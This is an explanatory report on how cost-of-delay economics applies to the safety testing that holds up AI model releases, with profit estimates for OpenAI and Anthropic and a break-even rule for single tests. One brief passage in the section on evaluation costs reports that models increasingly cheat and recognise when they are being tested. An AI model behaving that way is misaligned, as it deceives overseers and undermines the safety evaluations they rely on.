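# Cost of delay and safety work in AI model release decisions

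## What cost of delay measures and how AI models are released

Cost of delay is the profit a firm loses for each unit of time that a product is late to market. Product developers use it to put a monetary value on time, which helps them decide whether to pay for faster delivery, add a feature or run one more test. The idea dates from the 1980s, when consultants applied it mostly to manufactured goods. Software firms adopted it later.

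Companies that develop large AI models face the same trade-off, except that the delay comes from safety work instead of an extra feature. Before a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, its staff test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and they add protections where the results call for them. During this work, the company earns nothing from the public on a finished model. Skipping the work also risks harm, some of which may fall on people who never bought the product.

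### Life-cycle profit and the bill for lateness

Life-cycle profit is the total profit a product earns from release to retirement. Donald Reinertsen, the consultant most closely associated with cost of delay, told the consultancy Softhouse that a firm should count this profit the way its management already does in the profit-and-loss accounts. For software, that means subtracting both costs that grow with sales, such as customer support, and costs that hardly depend on sales, such as fixing bugs. For an AI model, the cost of computing answers also grows with use.

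Reinertsen formally defines cost of delay as the partial derivative of life-cycle profit with respect to the product's availability, as quoted in the newsletter of the software-productivity firm DX. This is how much profit changes when the release date moves slightly and everything else stays fixed. An extra week of safety testing rarely keeps everything else fixed, because it may change the product as well as the date. Cost of delay covers only the loss from the later date, and any benefit to the product is weighed against that loss.

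Firms usually work in whole weeks or months. Write V(d) for the life-cycle profit of a product that comes out d weeks late. The cost of delay in week w is then the profit lost by slipping from w − 1 weeks late to w weeks late:

C(w) = V(w − 1) − V(w)

The total bill for a product that is D weeks late is the sum of the weekly figures:

C(1) + C(2) + … + C(D) = V(0) − V(D)

If every week of delay costs the same amount, C, a delay of D weeks costs C × D. Often the weekly cost varies. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first two weeks cost $100,000 each and the third costs $250,000 because the firm misses a trade show. The three weeks cost $450,000 in total, $150,000 more than three times the first week's cost. Playbook's *Cost of Delay*, a guide from a vendor of project-management software, mentions missed trade shows for this reason and warns that six months of delay do not always cost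 six times as much as one.

A delay can also reduce sales after the product launches, because some customers buy elsewhere and don't come back. Playbook's spreadsheet example assumes that a one-month delay cuts sales by 10% in the first year, 6% in the second and 2% in every later year, and adds a month of development spending. The lost profit is about $330,000 after one year, $630,000 after three and more than $800,000 over the product's life, or 5.5% of life-cycle profit, so more than half of the loss comes after the first year. The sales percentages are Playbook's own assumptions about a typical market, and the example is more useful for showing how losses accumulate than for estimating their size.

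The cost of a delay is the most a firm should pay to avoid it, and the firm may be able to avoid it for less. In his conversation with Softhouse, Reinertsen gave the example of a project on which a week is worth $25,000. Spending $500 on faster shipping to save that week is a good deal, and so is spending $10,000 on a consultant, but the cost of delay is $25,000 in both cases.

### What the idea was meant to correct

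Reinertsen published an article in *Electronic Business* in 1983, while working at the consultancy McKinsey. An author's note at the bookseller AbeBooks credits it as the first to quantify the financial value of development speed. According to Playbook, the article warned that a product can lose 33% of its life-cycle profit by coming out six months late. By 1996, when Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho cited a McKinsey study in *New Product Development*, what is probably the same figure had become an average rather than a possible loss: companies lose 33% of after-tax profit when they ship six months late, against 3.5% when they overspend by half on development.

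*Developing Products in Half the Time* (1991), by Reinertsen and Preston Smith, showed firms how to calculate cost of delay from an ordinary profit forecast. Reinertsen's *The Principles of Product Development Flow* (2009) used cost of delay to put a monetary value on queues, spare capacity and the size of batches of work.

Cost of delay was meant to replace the intuition managers use to trade time against money. In Lean Magazine's *Getting flow into your product development* (2011), Reinertsen says that a project has goals for performance, schedule and budget, and that people trade these against one another because nobody can maximise all of them at once. He thinks their intuition for these trade-offs is terrible, since people on the same project who independently estimate its cost of delay give answers that differ by 50 to 1. He recommends converting every goal into life-cycle profit. If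 a new feature would add two weeks, and each week of delay costs €100,000, the team should add it only if it will bring in more than €200,000.

A stated price also lets people make decisions without asking their managers. Reinertsen (2011), in *Towards Developing Accelerators in Half the Time*, gave the example of Boeing's 777 airliner, where an engineer could accept a cost of up to $300 for each pound of weight saved, a supervisor up to $600 and the programme manager up to $2,500.

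Reinertsen also told Lean Magazine that 85% of product developers do not know the cost of delay on their own projects. His 2009 book puts the share who do know it at only 15%, in a passage quoted in a Vator review. Writers on product management often repeat this claim, but the evidence for it is thin. The interview gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. The Vator reviewer writes that the book's criticisms of industry come from Reinertsen's interviews, surveys and consulting. Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012), which Reinertsen co-wrote, gives an idea of how he ran such surveys. For a related figure, on how fully managers load their teams, he polled people attending executive courses at the California Institute of Technology. People who sign up for a course on product development, or hire a consultant in it, are not a random sample of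 the profession, and Reinertsen has a financial interest in the claim because he sells a remedy for the problem.

*Understanding the Magic of Lean Product Development* (Reinertsen, 2011) puts the range of cost-of-delay estimates at 50 to 1 for average intuition, 2 to 1 for average analysis and 1.2 to 1 for good analysis, but the only source on the chart is Reinertsen's firm's clients. Even if the ratios are right, they measure how closely estimates agree, not how accurate they are. Colleagues who use the same spreadsheet and sales forecast will get similar results even if the forecast is wrong.

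Share prices provide better evidence than a consultant's client list that delays cost firms money. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* looked at 101 firms around the date when news of a product delay became public, and found that their market value fell by an average of 5.25%, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. The fall is not a clean measure of cost of delay, because investors may also take the announcement as a sign that the firm has technical trouble.

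The cost of delay doesn't always justify releasing sooner. Cohen and colleagues modeled a product that can sell only within a fixed window, so every day of development is a day of lost sales. Even then, a firm can earn more by taking longer to make a better product, particularly when the new product's potential market is large and the product it replaces still earns a high margin. They give the example of a General Electric refrigerator whose new type of compressor failed in use, leaving the company to recall and fix more than a million units. The cost of delay also varies between projects. *Time-To-Market Is Not Free*, in the *PDMA Handbook of New Product Development*, puts it anywhere from under $1,000 to over $1 million a day, so an AI developer has good reason to estimate its own figure before basing an argument on it.

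### From the end of training to public release

Developers train a large model first on a vast amount of text and then, increasingly, by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful behaviour. The next steps differ between companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out one version for three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the document, but the order of the steps is still a useful guide.

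Safety work in the release process alternates between evaluations and mitigations. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves badly or is easy to misuse. A mitigation is a change that lowers the risk an evaluation finds, such as retraining, a classifier that screens requests for misuse, or restricted access. An evaluation doesn't make the model any less dangerous, so its value depends entirely on what the developer does with the result. A mitigation does lower the risk, but measuring by how much takes another test, so a mitigation usually leads to another evaluation.

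OpenAI judges the results against two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens a route to such harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development, and the 2025 text commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient.

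Each of these is a release gate, a requirement the developer must meet before releasing the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. As OpenAI explained when it published the framework, the group can recommend approval or refusal, or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections, after which the model is reviewed again.

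How much delay any of this causes depends on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the release date. A day lost on that path delays the release by a day, and Reinertsen told Softhouse that cost of delay is the value of time on it. For example, suppose a model's evaluations last three weeks after training ends, while other staff need two weeks to prepare the servers (both figures are illustrative). Cutting the evaluations to two weeks brings the release forward by one week. Cutting them to one week gains nothing more, because the servers are not ready. The three-week evaluations therefore delay the release by one week, so their cost of delay is one week of C.

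| Step | Kind of work | On the critical path? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing earlier versions during training | Evaluation | Usually not |
| Testing the finished model | Evaluation | Usually |
| Building safeguards | Mitigation | Only the part still unfinished when testing ends |
| Testing the safeguards on the model | Evaluation | Usually |
| Safety Advisory Group's advice and leadership's decision | Release gate | Yes |
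| Preparing servers, prices and documentation | Neither | Only if slower than the safety work |
| Preview for selected users, if any | Limited release | Yes, for everyone outside the preview |

OpenAI's framework gives no durations, so the last column is an inference from which tasks need the results of others. The framework does suggest ways to do the same safety work with less delay. OpenAI evaluates models during development as well as before release, plans safeguards ahead of the models that will need them, and wants evaluations that scale to frequent releases, with occasional deeper studies. Some work will stay on the critical path because final tests require the finished model.

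### Delayed training, delayed internal use and delayed public release

News reports tend to run together three events that cost a developer different things. OpenAI supplied an example of each in 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal use of Astra, then an upcoming model, wherever that use did not yet meet stricter security controls. The company announced the pause in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where it also said that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model.

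Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models meant for release. It also described a hold on the company's largest planned RL run, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The company was responding to the Astra results and to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

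OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 and first gave a small group of trusted partners a limited preview. OpenAI wrote in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that the US government had asked it to start this way. Testing continued during the preview.

Someone who reads only the headlines could easily miss these distinctions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) correctly reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run, but the picture caption said it had halted "frontier training".

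Only a delay to the public release costs the developer C directly, minus whatever preview customers pay in the meantime. A two-week pause in training delays the release by two weeks if the release is waiting only on training, and by less if the model would have had to wait for servers or safeguards anyway. Idle chips and staff cost money in either case. A pause in internal use loses no sales at first, but it slows research, and months later that may delay the release of this model or its successor. It can also slow safety research, which may be why OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first.

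Once a developer knows how many weeks of public release it would actually lose, it faces the same kind of decision as the one about Reinertsen's two-week feature. Another week of evaluation or mitigation on the critical path costs C, plus the staff and computing it uses. The developer has to work out whether that week of safety work is worth a week's delay.

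## Estimating what a week of delay costs

A developer can estimate C, the cost of a week of delay, in three steps. First, it forecasts its profit if the model is released on time and if it is released late. Second, it subtracts what its older models would have earned anyway. Third, it decides what to assume about how the new model's value falls as rivals catch up. This assumption determines whether a week's delay loses that week's profit, only postpones it, or also leads to further losses.

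### Two forecasts and the older model

Both forecasts should cover the same calendar period, which should be long enough to include any effect on later sales. The difference between the two totals, V(0) − V(D), is the cost of the delay, and dividing it by D gives the average cost per week.

It is tempting to take the new model's entire weekly profit as C. That overstates the loss, because a company with a late model keeps selling the old one. Write n for the company's weekly profit with the new model on sale, and b for its weekly profit with only the older models. The release is then worth

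g = n − b

per week. A developer that forecasts profit for the whole company has b in both forecasts already and shouldn't subtract it again.

Costs that are the same in both forecasts, such as salaries and rent, cancel out, so gross profit is a reasonable starting point. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, which for an AI company is mostly the computing needed to answer users' requests.

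*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers the company later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. If a safeguard would have shut those customers out, their payments don't belong in the forecast of revenue lost by delaying a release to build it.

### What GPT-5 earned in a week

AI companies rarely publish profits for a single model. The most useful public source is a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) uses press reports and company statements to estimate OpenAI's finances between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The paper counts this period as 127 days, or just over 18 weeks.

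Estimated revenue is about $6.1 billion, and the estimated cost of computing for users is a little over $4 billion. That leaves a gross profit of roughly $2 billion, a margin of about 30%. Dividing this profit by 18 weeks gives about $110 million a week. Using less rounded figures ($6.1 billion less $4.3 billion) gives $99 million.

Both numbers are estimates of n, the whole company's weekly profit, because they cover everything OpenAI sold at the time, including GPT-4o, the ChatGPT subscriptions and the service for software developers. They overstate g, because the older products would have earned part of that profit without GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues had no revenue data for individual models, so they treated all the products together.

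For illustration, the worked example in later sections assumes that the older models would have earned about half of this gross profit if GPT-5 had not come out. That makes C about $50 million a week. The Epoch figures allow a rough check on this assumption.

OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July 2025, the month before GPT-5 was released. If sales had stayed at $1 billion a month, the older models would have brought in about $4.2 billion over the 127 days, more than two-thirds of the actual total. The remaining $1.9 billion would be GPT-5's contribution. At a 30% margin, that is worth $32 million a week, so by this estimate $50 million is too high.

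However, the 30% margin may be too low for this estimate because it includes the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, which OpenAI would have paid with or without GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on computing for paying users, against full-year revenue of $13.1 billion. Those figures imply a margin of about 66% on paid use, which would make the extra $1.9 billion worth nearly $70 million a week. One correction lowers the estimate and the other raises it. $50 million falls between the two results, so it is a reasonable round number for a leading developer in late 2025.

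One further deduction depends on whose profit is at stake. OpenAI reportedly hands about 20% of its revenue to Microsoft. Sevilla and colleagues left this out of the gross margin because they wanted to know about the economics of AI models in general. A cost-of-delay estimate for OpenAI itself should subtract it, since OpenAI doesn't lose money that it would have passed on. On $6.1 billion of revenue the payment comes to $1.2 billion, which is more than half of the gross profit. (Microsoft also pays some revenue back, in amounts that are not public.)

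### Three ways a release can lose value

Suppose the new model adds $50 million a week in profit and its tenure would last 18 weeks if it were released on time. The total extra profit would then be $900 million. The amount lost to a delay depends on what ends the tenure.

**A rival's launch fixes the end.** If a competitor will bring out a better model on a certain date, each week of delay removes a week from the model's time in front. With a constant g and a planned tenure of T weeks,

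V(D) = V(0) − g × D, for D up to T

so C equals g, or $50 million. The total can't go above $900 million, because after 18 weeks there is no tenure left to lose.

GPT-5 roughly fits this description. Sevilla and colleagues blame its short tenure on competition and judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably passed the GPT-5 base model within three months.

In reality g isn't constant. OpenAI's revenue rose from about $1 billion a month just before GPT-5 to about $1.7 billion at the end of 2025. If revenue rose because the whole market was growing, a week's delay would have lost OpenAI the first week of GPT-5 sales, when revenue was lowest. If it rose because customers needed time to adopt a new model, the delay would have started the whole rise a week later, and OpenAI would have lost the last week, when revenue was highest. With a 30% margin and half the profit attributed to older models,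 the lost week is worth about $35 million in a growing market and $59 million with slow adoption.

**The whole schedule slides.** A delay may also push back the end of the model's tenure, for instance when a new rule or a chip shortage holds up the rival by the same amount. The model then still earns its full $900 million, but later, so the developer loses only the interest. At an illustrative 15% a year, a one-week delay costs about $2.6 million, a twentieth of what it costs when the end date is fixed.

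Developers should be careful about assuming this case applies to them, because a delay is cheap only if competitors wait as well. Suppose a model comes out a week late and the company's own next model slips by a week as a result. The current model still gets its 18 weeks, so its accounts show almost no loss. But the company loses a week of the next model's extra profit. If every later release slips too, the company reaches each higher level of profit a week late, and it loses at least as much as it would have if the current model's end date had been fixed.

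**Customers leave for good.** Some customers who would have bought the new model may sign up with a rival and stay there. The developer then loses their future payments on top of the lost week:

C = g + s × n × L

Here s is the share of the business that leaves for each week of delay, and L is the number of weeks those customers would have stayed. If n is $100 million a week, and half a percent of the business leaves that would otherwise have stayed for two years, the permanent loss is 0.005 × $100 million × 104, or $52 million, and C roughly doubles to $100 million. If the same customers come back after 18 weeks, when the next model arrives, the loss adds only $9 million to C.

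### The scale in Anthropic's share prospectus

The GPT-5 figures are a year old, and the industry is much larger now. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the prospectus American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, and added third-quarter results shortly afterwards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports unaudited revenue of $16.956 billion for that quarter, or about $1.29 billion a week.

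The margin is higher too. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers. This implies a gross margin of about 85%, the same figure as in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. As recently as December 2025, Anthropic had projected about 40%, according to Sevilla and colleagues.

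These figures give a gross profit of about $1.1 billion a week, ten times the GPT-5 estimate. If older models would again have earned half of that, C is around $550 million a week.

That is probably too high for any one release, because delaying one model leaves Anthropic's others on sale. The margin may also be overstated. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic records sales through cloud companies' marketplaces gross, counting the customer's full payment as revenue. These marketplaces brought in 48% of first-half revenue. If the cloud companies kept 20% of those sales (an illustrative figure) and Anthropic booked their share outside the cost of serving customers, the true margin would be about 75%.

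A statistic from the filing could easily lead to an even larger overestimate. Lorica reports that models Anthropic had released in the six months before September earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. That share is an upper bound on what the new models added, because many customers who switched to a newer Claude model would otherwise have kept paying for the older one, at least for a few weeks.

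Anthropic also returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A company can lose money overall and still have a high cost of delay. The gap between Anthropic's 85% gross margin and its thin or negative operating result comes from research. In the first half of the year, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. Most of that spending would continue during a delay of a few weeks, so it appears in both forecasts and cancels out.

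Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation. The law therefore requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A company with this duty is allowed to accept a delay that costs its shareholders money.

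*Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives a more specific summary of the risk section, but ChatGPT wrote it, so it deserves less trust than the filing. According to the summary, Anthropic warned that it may delay, restrict or abandon commercially valuable models for safety reasons, and disclosed that it had held up the first stage of training one frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. As with OpenAI's pauses in training, the release may have been delayed by less time than the training was.

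The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus as less accommodating. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. He also thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The two readings are compatible, since a company can hold back one dangerous model without agreeing to develop all its models more slowly. An industry-wide slowdown would also cost Anthropic much less than a unilateral one, for the same reason that a sliding schedule costs little.

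### Dean Ball's argument about the earning window

In June 2026, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had been the main drafter of the US government's AI Action Plan, made the best-known public argument about the cost of delaying AI models, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Ball argued that frontier models are enormously expensive to train and that developers recoup a significant part of the cost in the few months after release. After that, the model falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink. He wrote that every week of delay is "eating into the narrow window" in which developers can cover their costs.

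He added that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell American AI to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred customers chosen by the government.

Ball was objecting to government limits on access to frontier models, not to developers' own testing. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he criticised the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model and a voluntary programme of 30-day government testing before release. He was about to join OpenAI to lead a new team on frontier AI policy. He kept the right to publish independently, but OpenAI would gain from shorter delays.

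The evidence supports his claim that the window is short. Gemini 3 Pro caught up with GPT-5 in about three months, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than half a year old. Whether a week of delay shortens the window depends on whether the rival's release is delayed too. A government rule that delayed every leading developer equally would mostly move the window later rather than shorten it, except where a competitor not covered by the rule could take the business.

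The cost of training is a weaker part of the argument, because once a developer has trained a model, it has spent that money whether it releases the model this week or next. The amount therefore drops out of V(0) − V(D). Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch and made $2 billion of gross profit during the model's tenure. On these numbers, OpenAI was $3 billion short without any delay, and a week's delay at $50 million would have made it $3.05 billion short. If the research had cost $1 billion, OpenAI would have been $1 billion ahead without a delay, and the week would still have cost $50 million.

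Some computing costs do raise C, because developers now commit to them in advance. Kahn notes that Anthropic must make much of its future payments to cloud companies regardless of how much its customers use. If a developer has already paid for the chips that would have served a late model, and they sit idle, it saves nothing on serving costs and loses the full revenue. With half of OpenAI's late-2025 revenue at stake, the loss would be about $170 million a week. A developer can usually use idle chips for research, which recovers some of the value.

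Past training costs can also matter if they leave the developer short of money. A developer that needs this model's earnings to train the next one may have to raise money on worse terms or train a smaller model if release is delayed. If replacing each lost dollar costs it $1.20, the developer should multiply C by 1.2. This may be a serious concern for a small company. Anthropic, however, had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so even a week of delay at $550 million would use up less than half a percent of that. Repeated delays would be harder to absorb, since the company has also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases and told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to pay for them.

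### Whether early models keep their customers

Assuming that customers leave for good can double C, so the assumption needs evidence. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice, Kahn reports, although the company has been offering discounts to those who sign multi-year deals with minimum payments. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver, less than it earned in the second quarter.

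Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a group of existing customers spent about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier, even after subtracting the spending of those who left. Lorica cautions that many of them started small. Still, the figure suggests that established customers don't leave at the first disappointment, which lowers the cost of delay. It also suggests that a customer who chooses a rival this month could be worth much more next year than the first bill implies, which raises it.

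The third quarter of 2026 provides a rough test of what happens when a developer falls behind. Mowshowitz thinks the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipped for a time relative to rivals', with users disliking several versions of its Opus model while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% over the quarter, though more slowly than in the second quarter, when it more than doubled. It added about $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before. Mowshowitz mentions other possible causes, including the season and customers' concerns about how Fable retains data, so weaker models may explain only part of the slowdown.

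OpenAI's revenue similarly rose from about $1.7 billion in December 2025, after Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5, to about $2.1 billion in February 2026. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2, reportedly after an emergency effort to respond to competitors, so it is hard to tell how long customers would have waited.

The financial data company PitchBook argues in *Anthropic* (2026) that customers are harder to dislodge than benchmark rankings suggest. It estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to 12 months, but says switching costs don't fade in this way, because companies have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into the systems they use to test and release software. This is an analyst's judgement, with no measurement of how many customers switch. If it is right, a developer with many such customers would probably lose little from a few weeks'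 delay, while a developer trying to win them from a rival can't easily make up for arriving late.

When the market is growing this fast, company-wide revenue can rise even as customers leave, and none of these figures isolates the effect of a late release. Still, they make a large permanent loss from a few weeks' delay look unlikely for a developer with an established business, so the worked example leaves permanent losses out of its $50 million figure. A newer company competing for its first large customers should include them.

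### How far the estimate moves

The table changes one assumption at a time. It starts from a gross profit of $100 million a week, half of which older models would have earned anyway, with a fixed end to the tenure and no permanent loss of customers.

| Change in assumption | C per week |
|---|---|
| None | $50 million |
| Gross margin of 25% | $42 million |
| Gross margin of 45% | $76 million |
| Older models would have earned 70% of the profit | $30 million |
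| Older models would have earned 20% of the profit | $80 million |
| The developer passes 20% of revenue to a partner | $16 million |
| Extra sales earn the 66% margin on paid use | $110 million |
| The developer has already paid for the computing, and it stands idle | $170 million |
| The rival's launch slides by the same amount | $2.6 million |
| Each week drives away 0.5% of the business for two years | $100 million |
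| Anthropic's revenue and margin in late 2026 | $550 million |
| The same, if the late model accounts for a quarter of the profit | $140 million |

The margins of 25% and 45% are the ends of the 90% range that Sevilla and colleagues calculated by varying their inputs. Their uncertainty about OpenAI's costs changes C by less than a factor of two. C depends much more on the assumptions that they didn't need to make. Without the two Anthropic rows, the estimates run from $2.6 million to $170 million, a ratio of 65 to 1, which is larger than the 50 to 1 that Reinertsen reported for people's intuitive estimates.

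A developer can narrow this range with information that outsiders lack. It knows its margin on paid use and how much computing it has already bought. It can roughly estimate what an older model would have earned from its sales in the weeks before and after earlier launches, though other events in those weeks will make the comparison less reliable. It will still have to guess when a rival will launch, but it can assign probabilities to the possible dates. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival's date is fixed and a 20% chance that the date will slip by the same amount, the expected cost is 0.8 × $50 million + 0.2 × $2.6 million, or about $41 million a week.

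## Deciding whether a test or safeguard is worth the time

A week's delay is worth accepting if the safety work done in that week prevents a larger loss. The two are hard to compare because the cost of the delay is fairly certain, while the loss probably won't happen but would be far larger if it did. A developer can compare them by multiplying the loss by its probability.

### The rule for one test

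Suppose a developer has a finished model and is considering one more safety evaluation. The model may have a serious defect, such as a way round its safeguards that would let users break into computer systems. Besides C, the decision depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the model has the defect
- d, the chance that the test finds the defect if it is there
- L, the developer's loss if it releases the model with the defect
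- F, the cost of fixing the defect before release, including any further delay
- t, the number of weeks the test adds to the critical path
- K, the direct cost of the test, such as staff and computing

Without the test, the expected loss is p·L. With it, the developer always pays C·t + K. There is then a probability p·d that the test finds the defect and the developer pays F, and a probability p·(1 − d) that the test misses it and the developer pays L. The expected total is

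C·t + K + p·d·F + p·(1 − d)·L

This is lower than p·L, and the test is worth running, when

p·d·(L − F) > C·t + K

In the worked example, C, the cost of delay, is $50 million a week. Suppose a test takes two weeks, costs $10 million and has a 60% chance of finding a defect that would cost $5 billion if released and $200 million to fix first. The delay and the test together cost $110 million. Catching the defect saves $4.8 billion, so if the defect is present, the test saves an average of $2.88 billion. The test therefore pays if p, the probability that the model has the defect, is above 110/2,880, or about 3.8%. At p = 5% the developer gains $34 million on average by testing, and at 2% it loses $52 million.

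F also depends on the cost of delay. If the fix takes three weeks, $150 million of the $200 million is lost profit, and the other $50 million pays for the work.

A test can also raise a false alarm. If it flags a sound model with probability f, and each false alarm costs A, the rule becomes

p·d·(L − F) > C·t + K + (1 − p)·f·A

If the test wrongly flags 10% of sound models and each false alarm leads to a needless $200 million fix, the break-even p rises from 3.8% to 4.5%. The developer can reduce this cost by investigating each alarm before fixing the model. At p = 5%, about three-quarters of alarms would be false, because sound models are much more common than defective ones. A week's investigation that always gave the right answer would cost $50 million, plus $200 million for the fix in the quarter of cases where the defect was real. That averages about $98 million per alarm, about half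 the cost of fixing every flagged model.

Some false alarms come from the people doing the scoring. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Two reviewers' scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's measured improvement over five months. A change of reviewer could therefore decide a release that depends on a score like this.

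### What the developer stands to lose

L here is a private loss, meaning harm the developer itself pays for, including the cost of withdrawing the model, lost customers, lawsuits and action by regulators. The first two follow from the figures already used for C. Withdrawing the model for six weeks would cost $300 million at $50 million a week. If customers who account for 5% of a weekly gross profit of $100 million left for two years, the developer would lose another $520 million.

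The cost of lawsuits is harder to estimate, but AI developers already face them. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 complaints filed against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but also of rushing from one model release to the next with insufficient safety testing. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the same consumer-protection approach won $942 million from Meta. That case was about social media, so the amount is only a rough guide to what lawsuits over AI could cost.

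Regulators can impose fines of a similar size. When Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, investigated the social network X over sexualised images made with xAI's model Grok, it could fine the company up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ten per cent of OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue would be $1.3 billion. A court may also make a developer do the work it skipped. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that the MP Jess Asato wants an order compelling xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok.

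If all of this happened to one company at once, it would cost about $3.1 billion, so the $5 billion in the example is high for a developer of OpenAI's size in late 2025. With L at $3.1 billion, the two-week test is worth running only if p is above 6.3%. Even $3.1 billion is too high for L, which should be an average over everything that might follow a release, because many defects would never lead to a fine or a lawsuit. A bigger company would pay more in fines set as a share of revenue, but each week of delay would also cost it more.

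L leaves out harm that the developer never pays for. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing says little about risks to everyone else.

### Direct costs and the chance of finding anything

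The direct cost of an evaluation is usually small compared with the cost of the time it takes. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running nine models through nine benchmarks at about $40,000, or about $320,000 if everything is run eight times. One run of PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. These benchmarks measure general ability, and some safety evaluations need more expensive materials. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the head of the testing company EquiStamp said that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that thorough and timely testing of new abilities might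 cost millions of dollars a year.

At $50 million a week, a late release costs about $300,000 an hour. The $320,000 set of benchmarks costs as much as 65 minutes of delay, and a hundred vulnerabilities at the top price cost as much as a day and a half. So a developer should be willing to spend heavily on computing and staff if that shortens a test that is holding up the release. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap. Limiting access this way saves a little computing, but it either lengthens the test or lowers the chance of finding a defect.

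Money also affects d directly. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that an AI agent's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computing, so a test that allows little computing can miss something a well-funded attacker would find. Repeating a test also helps. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt has a 10% chance of showing it, and eight independent attempts have a 57% chance.

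Repeating a test won't help if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being evaluated. The example assumes 60%, but the true figure could be much lower for this kind of defect.

### Results that cannot change the decision

The rule assumes that the developer will fix a defect if the test finds one. If the developer would release the model anyway, the test costs $110 million and saves nothing. The rule is an application of what decision theorists call the value of information, the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. That value comes entirely from the chance that the information will lead to a better choice.

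Zhang and Esposito prove a version of this for an AI agent already in use. If the firm has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation doesn't reduce its expected losses, no matter how often it evaluates or how large the sample is. The argument also applies before release, because it relies only on the firm doing the same thing whatever the result.

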